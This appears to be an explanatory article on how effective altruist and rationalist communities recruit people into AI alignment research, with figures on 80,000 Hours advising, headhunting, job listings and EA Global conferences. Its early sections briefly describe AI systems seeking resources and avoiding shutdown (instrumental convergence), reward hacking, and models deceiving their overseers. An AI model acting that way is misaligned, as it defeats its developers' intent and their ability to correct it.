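# Effective altruist and rationalist networks as a route into AI alignment research

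## The two communities and how they reach researchers

Effective altruism (EA) and the rationalist community are overlapping movements through which many people have come to work on AI alignment, the technical research on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend. Effective altruists look for the ways to do the most good and consider risk from advanced AI one of their main causes. Rationalists gathered around LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning, and the essays of its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky. Members of both movements have written about AI risk, advised students on careers, organised conferences and courses, and paid for salaries and offices for people who took up alignment work. They have tried especially hard to reach machine learning researchers, who have the skills most alignment research needs.

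### Alignment research and its early reputation

Developers usually train an AI system by choosing something they can measure and adjusting the system until it scores well. The measure rarely captures everything they care about. A recommender system that maximises clicks, for instance, may do so by showing people material that misleads or divides them. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a leading AI textbook, argued in 2014 that this gap becomes dangerous as systems grow more capable: "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want." The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the example of an AI that runs a factory with the sole goal of making as many paperclips as possible, and ends up converting the Earth into paperclips. *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), by the charity evaluator GiveWell, stresses that the danger comes from the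 intense pursuit of a flawed goal, even by a system that bears no malice and understands what people would have preferred. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and with nobody able to switch the system off, so systems with very different goals might seek both, which researchers call instrumental convergence.

The word "alignment" has no single agreed meaning. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) quotes a common definition based on an AI's goals, values and behaviours, but adds that scientists do not know what coherent goals or values today's systems have, if any. In practice, much current research aims at "ensuring that AI behaves as intended." Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, separate three ideals: reliable performance of tasks, good effects on society, and avoiding a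 takeover by AI systems that pursue harmful goals. They trace the phrase "AI alignment" to work on takeover from around 2016, and say that academics and industry researchers then adopted the phrase and broadened its meaning. This makes it harder to count who entered the field and how. An engineer who trains a chatbot to follow instructions may call the job alignment without ever having met an effective altruist, while the question of whether models deceive their overseers has roots in the two communities' writing. AI safety is a broader term that also covers evaluation and policy work.

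Until the early 2020s, most academic machine learning researchers avoided the takeover problem. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, says in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that academics dismissed it as "very fringe". The interpretability researcher Naomi Saphra compares their reaction to people's suspicion of someone recruiting for a religion. The field was also tiny. According to GiveWell, Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford each had a budget of about $1 million a year in 2015.

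The state of the technology explains part of this. In March 2016 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, told a conference that "worrying about killer robots today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars" (Higginbotham, 2016, *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*). Machine learning researchers settle questions by experiment, and nobody then had a system capable enough to experiment on. MIRI's staff relied more on mathematics, formal logic and philosophy. Many of their ideas had first circulated on a mailing list about transhumanism, the project of using technology to overcome human limits.

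Surveys suggest that researchers doubted the value of working on the problem more than they doubted the argument for its importance. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a 2016 survey in which researchers with papers at two leading machine learning conferences read an excerpt from Russell's argument. About 70% agreed that it pointed to a problem of at least moderate importance. But 63% thought that working on it at the time was less valuable than working on other problems in the field, and only about 8% thought it more valuable. Non-respondents had more citations and more years in the field than respondents, so the figures may represent senior researchers less well.

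*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports an October 2023 survey that put the same questions to authors from six venues. This time 54% chose one of the top two grades of importance, up from 39%, and the share who wanted society to give safety research more priority rose from 47% to 70%. Respondents still did not generally rate alignment as more valuable to work on than other problems.

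Only 21% of the 111 AI experts surveyed for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) had heard of instrumental convergence, and those least concerned about AI risk were the least familiar with such ideas. The arguments may persuade people who encounter them, or people who are already worried may seek them out.

The scepticism was never universal. *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a post on the prominent rationalist blog Slate Star Codex, lists well-known professors and industry scientists who had raised the issue. The blogger, who had a side in the dispute, also complains that journalists kept quoting the same few doubters, but the list shows that some established researchers took AI risk seriously.

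### Where the communities overlap and differ

Effective altruists ask how they can do the most good with their time, money and resources, as the movement's own introduction, *Find the best ways to help others*, puts it. Two Oxford philosophers, William MacAskill and Toby Ord, founded several of its first organisations, and early members concentrated on causes such as malaria nets and deworming. To compare causes, the movement's funders typically ask how many individuals a problem affects and how deeply, how little money it already attracts, and how much difference more money would make. The obscurity of AI risk put professors off, but effective altruists found the cause attractive because so few people worked on it. GiveWell's staff gave this neglect, along with the high stakes, as their reason for looking into the subject.

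According to the Alignment Forum's history of LessWrong, Yudkowsky could not make as much progress on AI safety as he wanted, so he turned to teaching the reasoning skills he thought the research required, partly to find and train new researchers. The people who run LessWrong describe it more broadly today, as a forum for improving human reasoning and decision-making, and many of its users have no professional interest in AI.

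The two groups share readers, friends and donors. By July 2022, LessWrong and Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation that runs it, had received $760,000 from Open Philanthropy and $2 million from the Future Fund, both EA funders, as well as over $2.3 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, according to the EA Forum. But a person can belong to one group without belonging to the other, such as an effective altruist who spends a whole career on animal welfare or a rationalist who gives nothing to charity.

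### A short chronology

Yudkowsky's institute was founded in July 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of the rationality community*. In November 2006 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson became the main contributors to a group blog, Overcoming Bias, and in early 2009 he used his posts there as the first material for LessWrong. Around 2013 many core members stopped posting. Alignment Forum's *History of Less Wrong* attributes this partly to the growth of an in-person community in the San Francisco Bay Area, where the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) was teaching reasoning techniques mostly offline.

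Effective altruists built their own institutions in the same years. MacAskill and Benjamin Todd founded 80,000 Hours, a careers advice charity, in October 2011, and MacAskill and Ord founded the Centre for Effective Altruism in 2012. The first Effective Altruism Summit took place in 2013. By 2015 the conference series, EA Global, had three main events. Speakers at the largest, in California, included Russell and Elon Musk.

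Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) was a book-length academic treatment of the argument about AI risk, and Brundage (2015) reviewed it for the journal *Futures* in *Taking superintelligence seriously*. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with such risks, gathered signatures from prominent machine learning researchers for an open letter on making AI "robust and beneficial", and Musk gave the institute $10 million for research grants. Russell and colleagues founded the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence at Berkeley in 2016. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) describes how *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper published that same year, turned the philosophical worries into five technical problems. Machine learning researchers could now work on the subject with familiar tools. One of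 the five problems was reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted.

Jobs and training came next. Companies such as DeepMind and OpenAI hired alignment researchers. Paul Christiano, who led OpenAI's language model alignment team, left in 2021 and founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation group became the independent organisation METR in 2023. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs early-career researchers with mentors, rose roughly twentyfold in the three years before Transformer's article. Saphra says in the same article that safety is a "super, super hot topic" within academia. A student may now meet the subject in an ordinary computer science department, which was much less likely in 2012.

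### The main funder

Much of the money behind this growth came from Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety work, which was called Open Philanthropy until 18 November 2025. It began as a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). When it announced the new name, Coefficient Giving (2025) said it had supported AI safety since 2015 and had given over $4 billion across all causes with Good Ventures. The change marked a push to advise other donors as well, and staff turned its programme areas into funds that outsiders can support. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, reports that the organisation had put more than $205 million into work on "navigating transformative AI" since January 2024.

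A few EA-aligned donors also pay for many of the programmes that train alignment researchers. A newcomer may therefore take a course, receive a grant and join a nonprofit that all depend on the same funders, without thinking of any of the three as part of effective altruism.

### The channels

Funders and organisers call the work of bringing people into a field and helping them advance there field-building, or sometimes capacity-building. In AI safety it runs through several channels:

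- Writing: LessWrong, the Alignment Forum, the EA Forum and books such as *Superintelligence* set out the arguments for anyone who cares to read them. Yudkowsky's long fan fiction, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, also drew in people who later became prominent researchers.
- Advising: 80,000 Hours publishes career guides and a podcast, lists jobs, and talks to people individually about their plans.
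- Conferences and retreats: EA Global and smaller gatherings let students and working researchers meet people who already have jobs in the field.
- Student groups: university chapters run talks and reading groups. UChicago EA, for example, lists AI safety beside global health, biosecurity, climate change and animal welfare.
- Training programmes: MATS provides mentors, and ARENA teaches the engineering skills that alignment research calls for.
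- Offices and houses: shared workspaces and group houses, most of them in the Bay Area, put newcomers beside established researchers. In 2018 an effective altruist bought a 17-room hotel in Blackpool, England, to house people while they studied or worked on EA projects.

People tend to pass through several of these in turn, which makes it hard to credit a career to any one of them. The Chicago group's website, for example, refers visitors to 80,000 Hours.

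### Three questions about influence

A claim that a network "brought" someone into alignment research can refer to first contact, reported influence or counterfactual effect. First contact is the place, person or text through which someone first met the ideas. Reported influence is what people say mattered to their career decision. Counterfactual effect, the hardest of the three to determine, is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the programme or contact.

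Lena, an invented researcher, is writing a doctorate on computer vision. In 2017 a flatmate lends her *Superintelligence*. She reads half of it and thinks no more about it. Four years later a friend takes her to a student reading group on AI safety, and the next spring she books a call with an 80,000 Hours adviser, who introduces her to someone at a safety nonprofit. She starts work there in the autumn.

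If a survey asks Lena where she first heard of the ideas and what mattered most to her decision, she names the book for the first and the call, which came just before she applied, for the second. But without the call she would have applied a few months later anyway, because a friend from the reading group was about to send her the same job advertisement. The call's counterfactual effect is those few months, and the book may have had no effect. The reading group, which she doesn't mention, may have had the largest effect, because without it she would never have booked the call. Lena cannot check any of this, because she cannot observe what would have happened otherwise.

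The student group and 80,000 Hours could each fairly count Lena as a success, so adding their totals would count her twice. If the other eleven members of the reading group went into banking, a survey of alignment researchers would reach Lena but none of them, and the group would look far more effective than it was. This is selection bias, which arises when the people studied differ systematically from those the conclusion is about.

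Researchers and organisations have gathered several kinds of evidence on these questions, and each has its own use:

| Kind of evidence | What it can show |
|---|---|
| Programme records | How many people a programme reached, and what they told its staff about changes to their plans |
| Surveys of the communities | Where members first met the ideas, including members who never worked on AI |
| Surveys of people in or near the field | Which people, texts and programmes they credit for their path |
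| Researchers' own accounts | The order of events in a single career, and the reasons the person gives for each turn |
| Reactions of researchers who stayed out | What failed to persuade them, or put them off |
| Outcome studies and trials | Where participants ended up and, with a good comparison group, how far the programme caused it |
| Ethnography | How members live, work and judge ideas from day to day |
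| Co-authorship data | Who writes papers with whom, though not who recruited whom |

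## What 80,000 Hours' records show about advising, headhunting and job listings

80,000 Hours has published reviews of its own work since 2012, with counts of the people it advised, the jobs it listed and the careers it believes it changed. Its staff collect these figures and choose which to publish. In a review covering 2023 to mid-2025, 80,000 Hours warns that keeping the document short made it "more positively framed than it otherwise would be".

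### How advising works

Applying for an advising call takes about ten minutes. Huon Porteous, who runs the career services team, says the form has only two substantive questions: which problems the applicant thinks are most pressing, and which careers they are considering. On 80,000 Hours' application page, *Talk through what's happening in AI* (as of late November 2026), staff suggest that people first read the career guide, listen to a podcast series on effective altruism or take an introductory EA course. The call will therefore rarely be an applicant's first contact with these ideas.

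An automated system makes the first assessment of each application, using criteria that staff developed from over 20,000 applications they had reviewed by hand. Where staff are highly confident that the system matches their own judgement, its decision can stand without a human reading the form. Applicants hear back within two to three weeks. Staff often refer rejected applicants to someone else or suggest something to read. Anyone can use the AI adviser, a chatbot that recommends jobs. The September 2026 version of 80,000 Hours' application page, *Get free, personalised advice on your highest-impact career*, describes the chatbot as experimental. Porteous says reviewers make mistakes. The team once rejected his application, and he knows of others who went on to successful careers after a rejection.

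Before their call, advisees fill in a document about what they count as a positive impact, which problems they want to work on and which careers attract them. 80,000 Hours' advisers write that advisees consistently name this document as one of the most valuable parts of the process, and that working on it for an hour can help even without the call.

The call takes place over video. With someone early in their career, the adviser usually asks about their current path, then sets their skills aside to discuss which of the world's problems matter most. The adviser and the person then return to the person's skills and interests, compare some options and plan the coming weeks and months. Advisers do not usually edit CVs or rehearse interviews. They hold 10 to 12 of these conversations a week, often with the goal "to change how someone thinks about a problem", according to 80,000 Hours' *Open position*,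 a job advertisement from May 2026.

After an advising call, the adviser may introduce the person to a hiring manager, a funder or someone who already works in the field. 80,000 Hours made over 1,500 such introductions in 2025. It tells these contacts that simply describing an ordinary working day or explaining how they got their job can help. Meeting someone in the field can also make a newcomer feel that they could work there too. Staff find these contacts among former advisees, at conferences such as EA Global, through referrals, and by writing to people whose work they admire. An outsider who takes a call will therefore tend to meet people the network already knows.

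Advisees can also let staff recommend them for jobs, and get an invitation to an online group of past advisees. Some stay in touch with their adviser or have a second call. The team has made small grants to help people change careers.

### More applications, fewer calls for each one

Applications grew more than tenfold between 2020 and 2024, while calls grew less than fivefold:

| Year | Applications | Calls | Calls per 100 applications | Mean usefulness rating (1–7) |
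|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 909 | 284 | 31 | 5.91 |
| 2021 | 2,193 | 831 | 38 | 5.98 |
| 2022 | 5,663 | 1,423 | 25 | 5.88 |
| 2023 | 7,949 | 1,507 | 19 | 5.91 |
| 2024 | 9,444 | 1,317 | 14 | 6.03 |

Calls per 100 applications is only a rough guide to an applicant's chances, because some people apply twice or have several calls, and a December application may lead to a January call. *Our advisors want to talk with more people than ever before* (2022) says 80,000 Hours spoke to about 50% of applicants in 2021, while the table shows 38 calls per 100 applications. The organisation has since revised some of its older figures. The fall after 2021 is too large for these discrepancies to explain.

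Much of the fall in the ratio came from the growth in applications. The newsletter's subscriber list tripled over the same four years, and Porteous says the team has made the application form easier to complete. Both changes probably brought in people with only a mild interest, so a strong applicant's chances may have fallen much less than the ratio did. The number of advisers also limited how many calls the team could offer. By the September 2025 review, staff had raised the bar for acceptance, which cut the number of calls by about 20%. The team had four advisers at the end of 2025, and the organisation advertised for up to three more in May 2026.

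Tighter selection makes it harder to tell from advisees' later careers whether the calls helped. If advisers speak to the most promising 14 of every 100 applicants, many of those 14 will do well even if the calls change nothing. Rejected applicants make a poor comparison group because staff turned them down for lacking the qualities that predict success. Separating the effect of a call from the effect of selection requires an experiment, and there has been a trial of similar calls.

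The mean usefulness rating stayed close to 6 out of 7 throughout. People who have just had a free hour with a well-informed adviser may rate it highly and still keep their old plans. The application page also reports that 95% of advisees would recommend the service and that 76% changed their plans to something with "higher impact". The 76% figure is more relevant because it concerns changes of plan, but it relies on the advisees' own judgement, and the page does not give the number of respondents.

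### The 2025 decision to concentrate on AGI

80,000 Hours had ranked risks from AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, but still advised people on other causes. In early 2025, it announced that it would put its proactive effort into helping people work on a safe transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match humans at most intellectual work. Its staff thought that AGI was plausible by 2030, that too few people were working on the risks, and that there was still time to influence laws and norms before they settled. 80,000 Hours planned to publish almost nothing new on unrelated causes. It would keep listing roles in those areas on its job board, but more selectively.

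The decision changed advising less than some other programmes, because advisers already gave priority to people interested in AI. According to Porteous, the team still speaks to people considering other problems on its list, including animal welfare, but sets a higher bar for applicants whose main interest is not AI. It now also approaches talented people who could contribute to AI safety soon and offers them calls. On its current application page, the team says it focuses on people "in a position to make a big difference soon", which often means at least five years of work experience. The advisers had earlier described their typical advisees as early or mid-career, often aged 20 to 40.

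This kind of outreach could have a larger counterfactual effect than ordinary advising. An experienced machine learning engineer who has never considered safety work might not consider it for years without an invitation, whereas someone who has read the career guide and applied for advising may already be moving toward the field. The published totals do not separate the two groups, so outsiders cannot check this.

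One commenter on the announcement objected that the change would make it harder for people to start working on other causes. They argued that even someone who expected AGI within five years should want experts on nuclear weapons and pandemics doing their best work. They would have preferred a separate organisation for AI. A staff member replied that the website did not reflect how urgent the staff thought AI was, and that the staff wanted to be honest about their views.

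According to 80,000 Hours' *Our mistakes*, the organisation gave its keenest readers the mistaken impression between about 2017 and 2019 that it cared about little except AI. In an informal poll in early 2020, engaged effective altruists thought that 80,000 Hours valued AI careers, relative to other work on the long-term future, two to five times as highly as its staff did. By July 2022, the staff thought their recent content had probably understated the priority they gave to AI.

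### Headhunting

80,000 Hours also looks for candidates on behalf of employers. It first did so from 2018 to January 2021, then stopped, partly because early data suggested that advising was more cost-effective. It started again in 2023, when there were more jobs to fill and its staff knew more possible candidates.

80,000 Hours' *Headhunting Associate / Specialist*, a 2026 job advertisement, explains how a search works. A hiring manager describes the role, and software searches a database of more than 16,000 people. A headhunter refines the scoring criteria with the help of a language model, looks through the top 100 to 300 names and sends the best to the employer. In 2025 the team had automated so much of this that a search took five minutes of human work instead of two to five hours. It later decided that a few excellent searches for leading organisations were worth more than many good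 ones, and the 2026 advertisement again allows two to five hours per search.

By September 2025 the team had run 491 searches since the restart and knew of 24 placements on which the search had some counterfactual effect, or about one for every 20 searches. Some of the later searches may not have had time to lead to a job. In 15 cases from 2025, staff judged that the search had an effect because the employer had not been considering the person, who had not applied by any other route. That is fairly good evidence that the search changed who got the job, but weaker evidence that it brought anyone into the field, since the person hired might have come from another AI safety organisation.

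The service has since grown. Lucia De Santis reported in *80,000 Hours is hiring for 6 roles across our headhunting* (August 2026) that it had helped place more than 40 people since 2025. In the most recent quarter, the team ran 187 searches for 79 organisations, and hiring managers contacted suggested candidates more than 2,000 times. But about half of the people hired for the roles it ran searches for had never been in its database, so even a perfect search would have missed them.

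### The job board

The job board listed 5,498 vacancies in 2024, three times as many as in 2020, and users clicked through to them 961,519 times. Some of the listings are at AI companies, a practice that people worried about AI risk disagree about. Better evidence comes from a 2025 survey of 91 organisations, through which 80,000 Hours learnt of around 181 new placements, according to its *Half-year update* on the second half of that year. At the 45 organisations that gave usable answers, people who came through the board made up about 20.8% of top candidates. Employers also received more weak applicants from the board than in 2024, but their median rating of it was still 8 out of 10.

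Employers can compare the board's applicants with everyone else who applied, so their answers are more informative than clicks. But only half of the organisations gave usable figures for top candidates, and those that rely on the board may have been more willing to answer. 80,000 Hours' count of placements also includes fellowships, volunteer positions and places on training programmes such as MATS. An applicant who found a vacancy on the board might otherwise have seen it on the employer's own website a week later. However, many people never report that they got a job this way, and 80,000 Hours has estimated that the true number of placements could be up to three times its count.

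### Paid advertising

Between 2023 and mid-2025, 80,000 Hours spent $4.8 million on social media advertisements and on sponsoring YouTube creators. On average, the results met or exceeded the staff's expectations, and the newsletter grew from 279,037 subscribers at the end of 2022 to 562,535 two years later. But when staff analysed the impact in the second quarter of 2025, they found that the advertisements were attracting especially promising users less cost-effectively than they had hoped. They cut the marketing budget from about $3 million a year to about $1 million and put more effort into making their own videos. The first video, about a scenario of rapid AI progress called AI 2027, had over five million views by the time of the review.

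The review gives no cost per promising user, so outsiders cannot compare advertising with other ways of recruiting, such as student groups. But the finding shows that audience figures are a poor guide to recruitment, because the organisation had doubled its mailing list in two years and still found too few of the people it wanted for the money it spent.

### Scoring changed careers

80,000 Hours has long tried to measure its effect on careers more directly. In 2020 its goal was still to increase "the number of plan changes we cause", Todd wrote in *80,000 Hours Annual Review* (2021).

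In the appendix to its 2018 review, 80,000 Hours described how it scored changes to people's plans at the time. It counted anyone who told staff they had changed their plans because of the organisation and expected to do more good as a result. Staff gave each change 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 points, depending on how likely it was to have happened anyway and how much it added to the person's impact. Starting graduate school with the aim of working on AI safety might score 10 points, and becoming an AI strategy researcher at OpenAI might score 100. For the highest scores, staff interviewed the person and typically asked organisations in the field to estimate the value of the change.

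The totals depended heavily on a few people. 80,000 Hours recorded 1,713 points in 2018, 23% fewer than in 2017, because the 2017 figure included one career worth 1,000 points. Without that person, the total would have risen by 28%. Of the 267 people it advised by call between 2014 and 2016, only four had made a 100-point change by the time of the review. The number of small changes depended partly on how hard staff looked for them. It fell by about a quarter in 2018, which staff attributed mainly to removing several prominent survey requests from the website.

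Two organisations that help the same person may each count the whole career, as in Lena's case. The appendix also describes the opposite problem, where neither can claim any credit because either one's help would have been enough.

Zac Kenton's career shows how hard it is to separate the effect of advising from other influences. In 2016 Kenton, now a research scientist at Google DeepMind, was finishing a doctorate in theoretical physics and planned to stay in academia. He came across effective altruism in the 80,000 Hours career guide, joined the community and decided to move into AI safety. He then worked as a data scientist with colleagues who shared this interest. He had already chosen the field before his advising session, but the adviser introduced him to safety researchers and helped him plan how to publish in machine learning. Kenton says such introductions played a big part in getting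 him an internship at the Montreal institute MILA. The session seems to have mattered more than the guide in getting him into the field, though the guide seems to have had more influence on his decision to enter it.

Most of what the records contain about machine learning researchers is stories like this. The published totals for calls, searches and placements combine researchers with policy staff, operations managers and everyone else. In 2018, however, the staff did report fewer moves into technical AI research, because they had raised their bar for recommending it.

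According to the appendix, 13 people with 100-point changes in 2017 and 2018 named the most important factor in their change. Five chose advising, four chose talking to someone in the community and two chose the organisation's online research. People with 10-point changes named the online research most often. Of the 22 people in this group in 2018 who said how they first heard of 80,000 Hours, eight had heard of it through the effective altruism community, and so had contact with the network before any advising.

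In 2019, Ajeya Cotra, an analyst at the funder now called Coefficient Giving, found that the scores were too high. She contacted some of the people behind the highest-rated changes and asked in more detail what would have happened without 80,000 Hours. Some described a much smaller role than the organisation had claimed. Cotra estimated that the 2018 evaluation had overstated 80,000 Hours' impact on the careers it tracked by a factor of two. When staff reviewed their own cases, five careers that had scored 100 or more no longer met the standard. The staff concluded that they had been too optimistic, especially about people with existing ties to effective altruism, whom the community often helps to change careers anyway.

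The staff replaced the points with two new methods. The simpler one counts people who took a different job or course and say there was at least a 30% chance they would not have done so without 80,000 Hours. In a 2022 survey of 2,138 users, 1,021 said the organisation had increased their impact, and 266 of them met this test. If that chance was exactly 30% for each of them, the organisation would have changed only about 80 careers. Another 26 people said it had reduced their impact, some because it demoralised them and others because it led them into work that didn't suit them. People who lost interest after reading the website were probably less likely to answer the survey.

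The second method relies on detailed case studies of the most valuable changes. Staff put little weight on the resulting scores, which take hundreds of hours to produce, lag years behind the events, and often differ between raters. Most are also based on interviews by the organisation's own staff, whom interviewees may not want to disappoint. The scores depend heavily on how much good the rater thinks an AI safety career does. Someone who thinks the risk from AI is imaginary, or that new recruits speed up AI development, could rate the same careers at zero or below.

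Staff now track several kinds of evidence, including user surveys and simple counts such as engagement hours and clicks on job listings. They can measure these counts quickly and expect higher engagement to lead to career changes, although their experience with advertising shows that a larger audience may bring in few of the people they want. The May 2026 job advertisement for advisers lists analyses of "whether advising is working" among the projects a new recruit could design and run.

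## Conferences, retreats, shared offices and group houses

Conferences, retreats, shared offices and group houses let newcomers spend anywhere from a weekend to several years around working researchers. An advising call, by comparison, lasts about an hour, and the two people on it may never speak again. The best figures are for EA Global, the conference series that the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) organises. There is much less evidence about the offices and houses, and most of it is individual stories.

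### What happens at EA Global

EA Global's organisers choose who may attend, and one application covers all of a year's conferences. CEA places the people it admits among those "starting to pursue substantial actions" on effective altruist principles. Other events are easier for newcomers to attend. Local groups organise EAGx conferences for people who have engaged with the movement more than once, and CEA counts its EA Summits as introductory events. In May 2026 David Solar, one of the EA Global organisers, told hesitant readers in *David Solar's quick takes* that the bar was "more accessible than people often assume", and encouraged anyone working on an important problem, or seriously exploring one, to apply.

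CEA puts recordings of many talks online, so attendees travel largely for the one-to-one meetings, which they arrange through a conference app, often filling their schedules before they arrive. In *10 Years of EA Global* (2025), a collection of staff memories, Frances Lorenz describes her first conference, in London in 2021. After hearing constant advice to book meetings, she wrote to many strangers and found that most wanted to help. The head of a nonprofit contacted her first, offering advice because he had seen that she was trying to build an AI safety community. Her colleague Robert Harling pushed himself to book eleven meetings at an online conference during the pandemic, and by 2022 people were asking to meet him.

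Employers set up stands, and some attendees come mainly to look for work. Others want collaborators, funding or comments on a project. Amy Labenz, who directs CEA's events, used to collect photographs of people being hired. Academic groups also attend. Eight people represented MIT FutureTech, a university research group, at the London conference in May 2026, where they met staff from the funder Longview Philanthropy, the research organisation Epoch and the British government's AI safety institute, among others (MIT FutureTech, 2026).

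Most people who attend an effective altruism conference already know something about the movement, so the conference is more likely to turn an existing interest into a plan than to introduce them to the ideas. In *Getting Good*, Levov (2026) describes attending the New York conference in October 2025. He had first heard the ideas years earlier, when Zachary Robinson, now head of CEA, gave a talk at a college near the farm where Levov worked. Levov and his friends spent the rest of that afternoon arguing against them.

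### Attendance since 2015

The first three EA Global conferences took place in California, Oxford and Melbourne within one month in 2015. The California conference was held at Google's offices in Mountain View. The Melbourne one was more modest, and one attendee remembers carrot sticks, corn chips and hummus for catering. He knew nobody when he arrived, and later worked with many of the people in the conference photograph.

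The movement grew until 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed and its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, who had been one of effective altruism's main donors, faced fraud charges. Engagement with most of CEA's programmes fell moderately in 2023 and 2024, then recovered:

| Events | Attendees in 2024 | Attendees in 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| EA Global | 2,294 | 2,943 | +28% |
| EAGx and similar | 2,866 | 3,238 | +13% |
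| EA Summits | 409 | 1,095 | +168% |
| Virtual events | 1,230 | 2,630 | +114% |

Each row counts a person once, however many of those events they attended. CEA says EAGx grew by 20%, but its own counts work out to 13%. The introductory events grew fastest, and their attendees are the furthest from taking a job in any field.

EA Global London in June 2025 drew 1,596 people, making it the largest EA Global up to then, according to Harling's *A reflection on EA Global London* (2025). The net cost was about $850 per attendee, or roughly $1.4 million in total. An EAGx conference can be much cheaper. Herbert's *EAGxAmsterdam 2025* reports a cost of €387 for each of the 517 attendees that December, down from €586 at the previous year's event in Utrecht.

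The organisers expected over 1,000 people in San Francisco in February 2026. By early May, the London event had received more applications than in 2025, and Solar predicted another record. Robinson told the news agency AFP "We're on an up right now", and pointed to attendance in New York that October as a sign of the movement's recovery (eNCA, *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story*, 2026).

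These totals include people who work on malaria, farm animals or pandemics, so attendance can double without a matching rise in the number of alignment researchers. Robinson says the movement currently emphasizes AI safety more than any other cause, but that it would be false to equate the movement with AI safety.

### What the follow-up figures measure

CEA and the local organisers ask attendees how many new connections they made. Since 2018, EA Global attendees have reported over 155,000 "meaningful connections", an average of eight or nine for each of the 18,000 attendees. Attendees in Amsterdam reported an average of ten. Harling guesses that people held more than 10,000 meetings in London in 2025, which would be about a dozen per person if each meeting had two people.

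Attending a conference in person seems to help people make more connections. The London conference of October 2021 ran both in person and online. In-person attendees reported an average of 10.24 new connections, compared with 2.41 for online attendees. Conversations at meals and in corridors probably explain part of a gap this wide, though the people who travelled may also have been keener to meet others.

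A connection made at a conference may come to nothing. After an EAGx conference in Cambridge, attendees rated about 1,700 of some 4,200 new connections as potentially "impactful", though the organisers warned that people are poor judges of this. One person who went to London several times wrote that they had kept in touch with almost nobody from the earlier visits. An introduction can also lead to a job years later, which a survey taken the week after the conference would miss. Angelina Li volunteered at the Boston conference in 2017, where Labenz wrote down her name, and five years later Labenz invited her to apply for a job at CEA.

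Attendees also rate the events highly. The 2025 London conference scored 9.07 out of 10 when CEA asked attendees how likely they were to recommend it to a friend or colleague "with similar interests to your own". About a third of attendees answered. Because of the question's wording, the score is weak evidence of how a sceptical machine learning professor would rate the conference. Attendees also judge EA Global to be five or six times as valuable as the best other use of their time. CEA calls this "high counterfactual value", but attendees have to guess how valuable the alternative would have been, and having just put money and effort into attending may bias their answers.

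CEA counts the people who recently took part in its programmes and now hold jobs it considers highly impactful, which is the closest it comes to measuring careers. The count rose from about 2,250 in 2024 to about 2,700 in 2025, though the 2025 figure is partly extrapolated because a problem at a data supplier stopped the count in November. CEA says the measure is still in development, and it covers all causes and all of CEA's programmes. As with advising, selective admission makes it hard to tell how many of these people would have found such jobs anyway. When a reader asked about CEA's effect on careers, a newly hired evaluator replied that this was a top priority but they were "still in learning mode".

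In a 2023 survey by the funder now called Coefficient Giving, 12% of respondents named the EA Global or EAGx conferences among the four main influences on their careers.

### Retreats and bootcamps

Retreats are smaller than conferences and usually by invitation. Organisers find promising students through university groups or earlier events and bring them together for several days with a few people who already work in the field. Bootcamps last longer and teach a technical skill, such as training neural networks or working out what happens inside them.

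Several workshops and bootcamps took place in the San Francisco Bay Area around 2022. Impact Generator was a series of small workshops on global catastrophic risks, and Icecone was a workshop on AI risk. The nonprofit Redwood Research ran a machine learning bootcamp called MLAB. Another bootcamp, REMIX, taught mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer the computations inside a neural network.

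A Coefficient Giving grantmaker who signs as Asya has published several accounts of how such events led to jobs. One student, Max, went to an Impact Generator retreat expecting to spend three days in the Bay Area. Someone he met there offered him work as a teaching assistant at Redwood's bootcamp and gave him three weeks to learn the material. He stayed for six weeks, and the teaching led to an internship. During the internship he got to know the grantmaker Ajeya Cotra, who had offered him a job by the time he graduated. Another student who took part in REMIX met researchers through it at a shared office in Berkeley and applied to intern at Redwood the following summer.

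In both cases the event gave the employer information it would otherwise have lacked when making its decision. A researcher who has watched someone debug code for three weeks knows more about them than an interviewer does after an hour. The student also learns what the work is like, and may decide against it. One Icecone participant left persuaded that AI safety mattered but less convinced that theoretical alignment research was the way to work on it. He now makes videos for 80,000 Hours.

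Asya suspects that meeting other attendees matters more than the teaching. People who have read about AI risk online often think about it in an "abstract or detached way", she writes, and meeting others at the same point in their careers makes them seriously consider changing jobs. She also thinks an event can have a sizeable effect without being exceptionally well run, whereas written material has to be exceptionally good. She says both points are generalisations from anecdotes.

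Asya chose people she thought were doing valuable work, and Claude, Anthropic's AI model, summarised their histories. Her team pays for many of the programmes these people mention and gave away over $150 million in 2025. The accounts show that a retreat can lead to a research job within months, but not how often this happens.

CEA has also moved toward shorter formats. When its staff redesigned their introductory teaching, they considered extending the usual eight-week course but chose an intensive four-day bootcamp instead, which they say shows promise. The organisation Kairos runs workshops for young people interested in AI safety, and Asya argues that funders and staff still neglect this kind of work.

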